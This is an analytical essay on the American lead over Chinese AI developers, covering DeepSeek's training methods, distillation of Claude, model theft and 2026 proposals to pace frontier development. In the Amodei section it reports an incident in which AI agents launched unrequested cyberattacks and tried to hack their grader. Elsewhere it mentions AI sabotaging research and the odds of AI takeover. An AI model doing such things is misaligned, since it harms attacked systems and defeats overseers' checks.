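| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 |

The median lead was seven weeks and the longest was 15. First place changed hands seven times in less than 14 months, the last time to Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI held first place for 84% of that time, but never for more than three and a half months in a row.

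Several of these changes are too small to be meaningful. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If the two were equal, OpenAI was first or joint first for seven months, from April to November 2025. In Epoch's earlier scores, Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead of GPT-5.2 after December, so Google would have kept first place until February. But longer spells in first place don't necessarily mean bigger leads, because a company can stay narrowly ahead for months by releasing one slightly better model after another.

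Leads between companies may have been longer in the early years. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic had clearly passed it by June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. OpenAI's lead at GPT-4's level could therefore have been as long as 15 months. Chinese models were also furthest behind in this period.

More recent scores are just as close. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch later estimated a 72% probability that Astra was more capable than Opus 5.5. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored five points above the previous record.

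Counting unreleased models could change the ranking of the companies. When Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview in February, the best public model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about four points lower. Anthropic may have been ahead for months while Google and then OpenAI led among public models. The other companies could also have had equally strong unreleased models without Anthropic knowing.

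A seven-week lead is too short for Greenblatt's Plan C, which needs at least two months. A company with that lead that kept one month in reserve could pause for less than three weeks. Even with the 15-week lead that OpenAI had with GPT-5, it could pause for only about two and a half months.

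## DeepSeek and how followers catch up

Chinese companies have usually stayed within months of the American frontier despite having far fewer chips. They keep up partly by learning from the leader and partly through their own research, which can continue if the leader slows down. DeepSeek has done both and has published detailed papers about its methods.

### How R1 caught up with o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. A reasoning model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also said that o1 did better with more of this training and more time to think. It kept the algorithm, training data and model size secret, and showed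 users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the preview of o1 and less than seven weeks after the full version. It published the weights and explained the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The starting point was V3-Base, a general language model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). DeepSeek first turned this into an experimental model called R1-Zero:

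1. The model receives a problem with an answer that a computer can check, such as a mathematics question or a programming task, and writes 16 attempts.
2. A simple program rewards each attempt for being correct and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.
3. The program compares each attempt with the other 15. An attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
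4. Training makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, within limits on how far the model can change at once.
5. The process repeats for 10,400 steps with 32 problems each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, for example, and only correctness counts, each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on training. DeepSeek's own researchers had invented this method, called GRPO. It takes less computation than the usual method, which needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict rewards.

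R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It selected good answers from the resulting model, added material on other subjects and trained on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. DeepSeek had to use other AI models to grade helpfulness and safety, but did so only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because a model trained against such graders for too long learns to exploit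 their mistakes. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero.

Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore came from a stage that needed checkable problems and computing power but no access to o1's hidden reasoning. However, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly.

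### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous training cost of $5.6 million is for V3, not R1. It covers the computing for V3's final training run, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. It leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and failed experiments, and the reinforcement learning that later produced R1. Analysts have estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and that the total cost of its servers was about $1.6 billion.

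A company that already knew the training method and could get the chips might repeat DeepSeek's final training run for about $5.6 million. Developing the method cost far more, so copying can be much cheaper than discovery, and the $5.6 million figure is a poor guide to the cost of independent research.

R1 was still efficient to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it took about a tenth as much computation as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess because details of its training are secret.

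### V4 and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

The computation needed for this kind of training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters in use. By that rule, V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3 had 16 months earlier. Training runs at the frontier have grown an average of 4.2-fold a year since 2018, a rate that would make them almost seven times larger over 16 months. DeepSeek seems to have been falling further behind in the size of its training runs and relying more on efficiency to make up for it. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as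 much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory to keep track of the text.

DeepSeek said that V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much to use as the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. It expected the price to fall sharply in the second half of 2026, when Huawei would ship large numbers of its Ascend 950 systems. But DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent in May, before those systems were due, so the price may reflect competition as much as the supply of chips.

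Reports conflict on which chips trained V4. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. But the South China Morning Post reported at about the same time that the leading Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training. Both could be true if DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for only part of the work. If it did all the training on them, it depends less on American suppliers than most estimates assume.

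### Knowing that something is possible

Followers learn something valuable as soon as the leader announces a result, even without an explanation. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company has succeeded, others know the effort is worthwhile and put their people and chips into it. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI also reports, based only on word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of the announcement.

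In an earlier case, a small team came close to matching a leading AI system with only a few clues about how it worked. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins in 2020, but the company at first described only the outline of its design. Within seven months, academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, with perhaps half the computation. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and closing that gap depended on details the academics didn't have.

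Nobody has measured how many months this kind of knowledge saves. It is also hard to keep from rivals. A company that announced a pause because its AI could do research would tell every follower that such an AI can be built.

### Published research and people who move

V4 shows how much a follower can take from the open literature. DeepSeek trained it with published methods for adjusting a model's parameters (Muon) and for predicting several tokens at once. It also adopted hyper-connections, a design that gives information more paths between a model's layers. Training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, so its researchers added a mathematical constraint that stopped signals from growing as they passed through. Because they had read the original paper, they did not have to invent the idea, but they still had to make it work in a large model.

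Published research also helps the leader, since American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and use GRPO. Epoch AI argues that such research closes the gap only if it helps the company with less computing power more than it helps a rival with more, and doubts that the difference is large. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they need to do their own research even though they can copy others.

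Researchers who change jobs can take unpublished ideas with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most important methods are simple enough to explain in casual conversation, and that former employees are a risk at every level of security. But researchers also move towards the leader. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. For China as a whole, staff moves may well widen the gap more than they close it, although one well-informed person moving the other way could pass on a great deal.

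### What American companies say about distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distilling them into one model. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed description. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies.

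| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, control of computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use by AI agents |

When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces the kind of step-by-step examples that developers hide.

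Other companies have reported similar activity. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that Google found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning. Google did not name those responsible. OpenAI named Chinese companies and described a "maturing ecosystem" that changed its methods as defences improved.

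CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and argues that even a third of this would exceed R1's whole fine-tuning set, 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, but DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. At the average length, its exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. The evidence of large-scale copying is therefore much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

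Even a small number of exchanges with Claude could have helped DeepSeek. R1's training method works best when a computer can check the answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task that is hard to grade reliably. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers, which could have provided the reliable grading that the method lacked for such tasks.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company says that the training data for V3-Base, an earlier model, consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of training. This does not cover later training stages or the accusations about Claude. Some in the Chinese industry have been more candid. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

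### How much distillation helps

When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, not far behind R1's 79.8%, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only one of the methods behind that result. From evidence like this, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company match broad capabilities with several times less computing power.

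But distilled models tend to do worse outside the areas their training covered. The ability to reason across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower can't get all of that ability by copying answers.

Nobody can separate the effect of distillation from that of a company's other work. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on practical programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because they distilled programming skills or because their developers concentrated on commercially useful work.

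American companies would find it hard to stop distillation without withdrawing their models. Customers can also use Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to share their requests with Anthropic. If a follower spreads its requests over several services, each service receives only a small part of them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that companies' technical defences will not deter Chinese developers and that the government has to act.

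### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Followers can buy more chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Epoch AI guesses that they have done enough of this to keep the overall gap roughly constant, but expects it to widen in the next few years as American companies build huge data centres.

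Better algorithms alone are unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, improved algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes more than two years. A follower that relied on algorithms alone would have to be more than two years ahead of the leader in research, despite having a tenth of the leader's capacity for experiments.

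Distillation could explain much of how followers keep up. At the frontier's usual growth rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs about 19 months to match one of the leader's training runs. If distillation made the company three to five times more efficient, its effective disadvantage would fall to between two and three times, and it would need about six to ten months. This is close to the measured leads of four to eight months.

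The match is suggestive, but the efficiency gain is Epoch AI's weak guess, and other explanations could fit equally well. If the guess is roughly right, ending distillation could lengthen the American lead by nearly a year, bringing it into the lower half of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the computing power probably can't fully keep up at the frontier, though it does not rule this out if there is another breakthrough like reasoning models. It thinks a follower can overtake the leader only through its own research. Copying and distillation mainly help a follower catch up, but once it has caught up, it can get ahead with a smaller discovery of its own.

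### How easily a state could steal a model

Stealing the leader's weights would let a follower skip all of this. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to do it, including bribery, hacking, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins. It defined five levels of security by the attackers each could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
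| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states, which can each mount more than 100 a year |
| 5 | Most of those states' top-priority operations, with perhaps 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion |

A government that believed AI would decide the balance of power would presumably make stealing the leading model a top priority. RAND found that level 5 security was not yet possible, and that some of the measures it requires might take five years to develop. It also found that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against a determined and capable state. Some of the experts thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

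Companies do not seem to have reached level 4 since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says the laboratories are not safe from a state that makes them a priority. Even at Google, which has a strong reputation for security, an engineer took more than 500 documents about chip designs.

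To use a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run it and some knowledge of its design, which the weights may reveal. RAND is therefore more worried about theft than Karnofsky was.

Algorithms are even harder to protect, because they exist in documents, code and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that an amateur with $1,000 could steal them in some ways. To stop the most capable states, a company might have to ban remote work, restrict travel and house researchers on site. These measures would slow research, so the leader would spend part of its lead on protecting the rest. A stolen method is useful only to a company with the chips and staff to apply it, and DeepSeek has both. The method may stay useful longer than stolen weights, since a company can use it in several generations of models.

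### What happens to each channel when the leader slows

The channels would not all respond to a pause in the same way:

| Channel | Effect if the leader stops improving and releasing models |
|---|---|
| Knowing what is possible | Ends once followers have reproduced the known results |
| Published research | Continues, because universities and other companies also publish |
| Staff who move | Continues until followers know the leader's existing methods |
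| Distillation | Weakens as the follower approaches the best model it can use |
| Chips | Continues, and lets the follower do more research |
| Theft | Can remove all of the remaining lead at once, but can't take the follower further |
| The follower's own research | Continues, and can take it past the leader |

A simple extension of the earlier budget in months shows how much this could matter. Suppose the leader stops with a lead of L months, and the best model it has made available is h months behind its best internal one. The follower moves at the leader's former speed until it reaches the available model. After that it has only its own research, which runs at a fraction i of that speed. It draws level after

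T = (L − h) + h / i months.

With a lead of six months, the leader has this long:

| Months of progress held back (h) | Own research at three quarters speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 10 | 18 |

If the leader has released everything, the follower's dependence on it does not make catching up take longer. Holding back models helps most against a follower that does little research of its own. For Mythos Preview, h reached about three and a half months, so values between two and four months are realistic. In practice, the change of speed would be more gradual, and theft or a leak by an employee would reduce h.

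Nobody has measured i, and the evidence is mixed. GRPO and the efficient design of V4 show that DeepSeek can develop important methods itself, and it would still have published research to draw on. But OpenAI produced the first reasoning model, and DeepSeek has little computing power for experiments. It seems likely that i is well above zero but below one, so a pause could last somewhat longer than the lead but not indefinitely.

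The value of i could also rise during the pause. The plans call for stopping at about the point where AI can take over AI research. A follower that steals such a system, or closely imitates it through distillation, can use it to speed up its own research and then no longer needs the leader. CNAS reports that MiniMax already says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. A leader that pauses at that point would have to keep its best model away from customers and thieves. It can refuse to release the model, but with security at RAND's level 3, a capable state could probably still steal it.

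## Proposals of 2026 to slow American AI development and stay ahead

In May 2026 Anthropic asked for a longer American lead but did not propose using it to slow down. By September its chief executive was arguing that American companies should slow down by up to the length of the lead they already have.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. About a week later the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which argues that the United States could start alone and bring in other countries afterwards.

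### Four rules for American companies

The group thinks the government could impose a temporary pause with almost no preparation by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and might skip it if dangerous abilities still seemed far enough away.

A second option would let training continue on a small scale. A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving its models. It could get around the 70% rule by having a customer generate training data and then buying the data. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations, and give auditors as much access as a privileged employee has.

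The 25% rule is harder to enforce because most research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator can't easily tell which a project is for. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with all its competitors. Companies might then keep their best methods out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The group would start with a floor of about 5%, so that little harm would result if companies used all of it for capability work, and raise it once the rule was producing useful safety research.

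Instead of setting these floors, the government could let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public might then get a new model before its developer's own researchers could use it. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI is capable enough to sabotage research and give its successor its own aims. It would have little effect if models improved slowly but a large one if AI was speeding up its own development, so people who doubt that AI will do this have less reason to object.

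In principle, the group prefers a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government might forbid work that exceeded 1% a month. This would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. It would also let companies move quickly while the danger was low and slow down later, when the group thinks extra time is most valuable. Fixed shares of computing power, by contrast, cause most of the delay early.

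But a limit on risk is only as reliable as the assessors' judgement. The evaluation organisation METR already assesses risk at several companies but does not quantify it. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Computing shares are a less precise measure, but they would be harder to abuse in these ways.

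The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start around the arrival of the Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting now would clearly be good, while others expect little or no benefit from it. They all support a trial, such as a safety floor of 5 to 20%.

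### How a lead of four to eight months becomes a year

The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, in line with most measurements. But it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

By the formula from the first section, China would catch up L / r months after a complete American halt, where L is the American lead in months and r is China's speed as a fraction of the former American speed. Catching up would take 12 months if the lead were four months and r were a third, if the lead were six months and r were a half, or if the lead were eight months and r were two thirds.

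While American companies were advancing, China seems to have moved at more than half their speed. At half their speed, it would have fallen another six months behind every year, and the measured lead has not grown that fast since 2024. The estimate therefore implies that China would slow down sharply after an American halt.

How soon Chinese progress slowed would also matter. If Chinese companies kept their old speed until they matched the American models already available, American companies could gain a full year only if they had withheld some of their progress. The table shows the speed of China's own research, relative to the former American speed, at which catching up would take 12 months.

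| American lead | If China slows at once | With 2 months of progress held back | With 4 months held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 6 months | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| 8 months | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

DeepSeek developed important methods of its own with few chips, so a fifth of American speed seems too low an estimate for Chinese research. Half seems plausible, but at that speed a year would require both a lead at the top of the group's range and about as much secrecy as Anthropic achieved with Mythos Preview. A year therefore looks possible but optimistic.

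A halt just after an unusually large advance would give American companies more time than their average lead suggests, and a halt just before their next one would give them less. Mythos Preview was one such advance, and if past trends continue, Chinese models as a whole will take about 11 months to match it.

Under the group's fallback, American companies can speed up again if China is about to become dominant. But the companies would have to notice this in time, and they can't test China's unreleased models. They would also be resuming a close race at a time when AI is much more capable than it is today.

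Security is a separate argument for slowing down. American companies can't reliably keep a determined state from stealing their models, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China may have it almost as soon as they do. The group suggests that if companies slowed down while rapidly improving their security, they might end up with a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most. China might also slow down for its own safety. For both reasons, each month of American slowdown would not necessarily cut the lead by a month.

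### Whether the risk figures add up

To illustrate the risk limit, the AI Futures Project supposes that going from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the limit, the United States could reduce that chance to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. The group says that with three leading companies, the average risk would be roughly 1% per company per month.

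A 1% monthly risk limit for each company keeps the total risk near 40% only if development still takes 18 months. Over that time, three companies at the limit would have a combined risk of 42%. But the limit is meant to slow them down. If they took an extra year, the same monthly risk would add up to 60% over 30 months. To end at 40%, each company would have to average about 0.6% a month. The average at full speed is about 2.5%, so the companies would have to cut their monthly risk to less than a quarter of that, as well as taking longer.

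The group offers these numbers only as an example and is highly uncertain about them. Eli Lifland's comparison of plans for AI 2040 gives a smaller reduction in risk, from the same 75% to 55%, for the plan closest to this one, a slowdown through domestic regulation.

Even 1% is extremely high for a safety limit. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is nearly 14,000 times as high per hour, and the harm would be far greater. The group accepts a 1% limit because it thinks even this would be hard to achieve during an intelligence explosion.

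### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei had long thought that slowing AI was impossible, because authoritarian countries would carry on. Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026) reports that he was still saying so in January 2026. On 12 September, he announced in an essay on his website that he had changed his mind.

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things persuaded him. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked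 computers.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
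3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would make it possible to check whether companies keep a promise to slow down. The slowing itself would come from the other two steps, which Anthropic can't take alone. Training would continue throughout, and companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models.

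Amodei argues in the essay that researchers could use the extra time to study current models, from which they can learn a great deal about how AI goes wrong. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that if a slowdown now gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the danger.

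The United States may not have that long. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could otherwise pull ahead. Amodei warns that those projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and might be able to dominate democracies militarily. If China kept developing AI at the speed the United States had before slowing down, a lead of four to eight months would allow a delay of only the same length.

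Moving slowly can delay AI development longer than stopping, but only if China is slower than American companies used to be. The table applies the same formula to a six-month lead and expresses speeds as fractions of the former American speed.

| Chinese speed | American speed | Months until China draws level | Delay to American progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
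| 1/2 | 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 24 months | 18 months |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 12 months | 9 months |

In the third row, American companies get the delay Amodei wants. But if they keep releasing better models, China has more to copy, and its speed might rise to three quarters, as in the last row. The delay would then be shorter than if the Americans had stopped completely. To get an extra year or two, the United States would probably need to restrict distillation, slow China in some other way or reach an agreement with it.

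Amodei's essay asks Washington to restrict China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), it calls for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and for action against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Anthropic's May paper proposes largely the same measures. The company now has both a plan to lengthen the lead and a use for it, but the restrictions might make China less willing to take part in the third step.

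### What the companies and the White House agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026): "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably too. Competitors usually agree less than this, but Altman's only specific promise was to admit evaluators, which did not limit how fast OpenAI could develop AI.

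In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes the argument against a commercial race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep the leading company in front. This is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the speed, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

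The White House took up the idea of outside evaluators in its Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to those Anthropic had taken. Advocating these steps does not oblige companies to take them, and his November essay still asks for a law that would make companies admit evaluators.

The law Amodei wants would also require companies to assess risks and undergo testing and audits. It would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. By then Anthropic had started working with its evaluators and taken other voluntary steps in the same direction, but Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Betz (2026) reports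 in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He is willing to have American companies slow down, but not stop, before China agrees to do the same.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He is less impressed by Anthropic's hope that other companies will copy its good practices, because he considers even those practices badly inadequate.

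### Officials in Washington and critics in China

American officials talked mostly about staying ahead. Days before the September essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei cited Bessent's view in support of his own. Both men think a Chinese lead would be disastrous, but that belief can also be a reason never to give up any of the American lead for safety.

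After the essay, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said that companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead was important. Qi (2026) reported both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump, who had posted repeatedly that week about winning the race.

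Johnson argued against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. A slowdown shorter than the lead would keep American companies ahead. But politicians may not trust any estimate of the lead, and current estimates differ by several months.

The American and Chinese governments did start to cooperate. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. In November Bessent described a dialogue on "super intelligence" in which the countries would exchange methods for testing models and tell each other about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

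Chinese commentators mostly read Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called the proposal hostile. He noted that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need Chinese cooperation but asks for restrictions that would slow China and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Qi quotes experts who think the American camps differ little because both want to contain China.

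Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a more personal blog post about the race a day after the essay appeared. He expected AI to match him at his speciality within six months to a year. If he worked more slowly or delayed his company's training, he wrote, other companies would develop the same models anyway. He also distrusted Anthropic and wanted the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone. Zhang (2026) translates the post, which had spread widely, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. One engineer's opinion is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it suggests that an American slowdown would not automatically persuade Chinese developers to slow down.

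Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that makes it permanently second, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China to encourage a mutual deal. Bauschard worries more about a large lead. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. He also objects that "the lead" is too vague, because China could be behind on the best model but ahead in robotics, manufacturing or everyday use of AI, which might matter more to its military power.

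### Treating the lead as a deadline

Both the AI Futures Project and Amodei assume that researchers can use extra months to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how productive their work would have to be. Gan treats the lead as a deadline, so no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The model represents the rival only through this deadline.

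In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly danger of catastrophe is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

h is the danger of using the current model, k is the danger of each further advance in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to S halves the danger. Slowing down reduces the danger from new advances each month, but companies spend more months exposed to the danger of using the current model. The extra time helps only if researchers use it to learn enough about safety.

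Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example, including 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% risk. Gan sets the risk limit at about 1.6% per company per month, and then works out whether companies can meet both the limit and the deadline:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of merely using the final model would be about 57 times the limit. Researchers have to halve it 5.8 times.
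2. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months.
3. They have 30 months: the original 18 and the 12 that the deadline allows.
4. Safety research therefore has to be at least 57% as productive as the example implies (17.2 divided by 30). If it isn't, no rule can meet both conditions.

In practice the requirement is higher, because companies also need computing power to develop the models. Gan proposes that they first spend a year only on safety research. Their computing power would quadruple in that time, so they could then repeat the original path of development with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the example implies, and at that level it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

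The 12 months are the disputed year that China is supposed to need. Putting shorter and longer deadlines into Gan's formulas, with the same risk limit, shows how much depends on it:

| Delay the lead allows | Minimum productivity for any rule | Productivity needed for the plan with safety research first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 78% | 103% |
| 8 months | 66% | 82% |
| 12 months | 57% | 69% |
| 24 months | 41% | 48% |

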